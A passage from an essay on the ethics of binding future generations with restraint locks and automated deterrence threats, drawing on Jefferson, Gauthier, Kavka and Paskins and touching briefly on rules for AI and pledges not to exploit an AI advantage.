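Both kinds of machine outlast the people who install them. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should lapse after 19 years so that one generation could not bind the next. Few countries have followed his advice, but constitutions can usually be amended. A machine with a strong barrier to override is harder to change than a constitution.

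The objection has less force when the rule only stops successors from doing what they have no right to do. Later voters lose nothing they were entitled to if their government cannot launch an unprovoked attack. They lose more if a lock prevents them from defending an ally or using a technology that could cure diseases. They lose the most under an automated threat, because it could involve them in mass killing over a quarrel they had abandoned.

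One of Gauthier's examples shows why a binding promise can be valuable and still turn out badly. You will help me only if I promise to help you in return, whatever happens. My payoff from exchanging help depends on luck:

- If we do not cooperate, I get 5 and you get 9.
- If we help each other, you get 10. I get 8 four times in five, and nothing otherwise.

On average I get 6.4 from cooperating, so I should want to make the promise. But if I am unlucky, I would be better off never having made it, and Gauthier concluded that it would then be irrational for me to keep it. You can foresee that I would return your help only if I were lucky, which would give you 8 on average, so you refuse to help. A lock that forced me to keep my word would make both of us better off on average, though it would leave me with nothing one time in five.

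When a state makes the promise, the generation that installs the lock benefits from a calmer rival right away, but the unlucky people who get the payoff of zero may be its grandchildren. Under Gauthier's test, the question is whether a person is better off than if she had never made the commitment. For a voter born after the decision, the fair comparison is with the world she would have inherited without the lock, including any wars it may have prevented before she was born. Nobody can measure that difference, but the comparison implies that a lock can be worth keeping even after it becomes inconvenient.

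The rule may also have been wrong from the start, or become wrong later. A lock that opens only after a nuclear explosion would stay shut if an enemy released an engineered disease that killed as many people. Rules for AI are more prone to this problem because the people writing them have to describe dangers nobody has seen yet. A flawed guarantee that each AI model passed on to the next would be especially hard to correct.

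Either kind of rule could contain errors, which is a reason to let later governments change it. The reason is stronger for automated threats, because their errors can start wars.

A government that inherits an automated threat also has to decide how to get rid of it. Grisez's principle would require it to dismantle the machine immediately. Kavka thought a state that already has a wrongful intention might be wrong to give it up if doing so would invite disaster. Barrie Paskins, whom McMahan quotes, agreed that deterrence is immoral but wanted to withdraw from it by stages. He compared deterrence to an affair with someone suicidally dependent on the relationship, which one should not end abruptly. A government could apply his approach to a machine by first restoring human control over the launch and then reducing the weapons.

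Designers of a restraint lock can give later voters a way out, such as a vote to renew it every 20 years or a right to withdraw after five years' notice. This makes the lock fairer to later generations but weakens the commitment, since a rival may start to prepare for war as the renewal or withdrawal date approaches. If the lock covers nuclear weapons, the rival would keep its own arsenal and could probably accept the notice period. The choice is much harder for a pledge not to exploit an AI advantage, because the rival might have no means of protecting itself by the time later voters withdrew.
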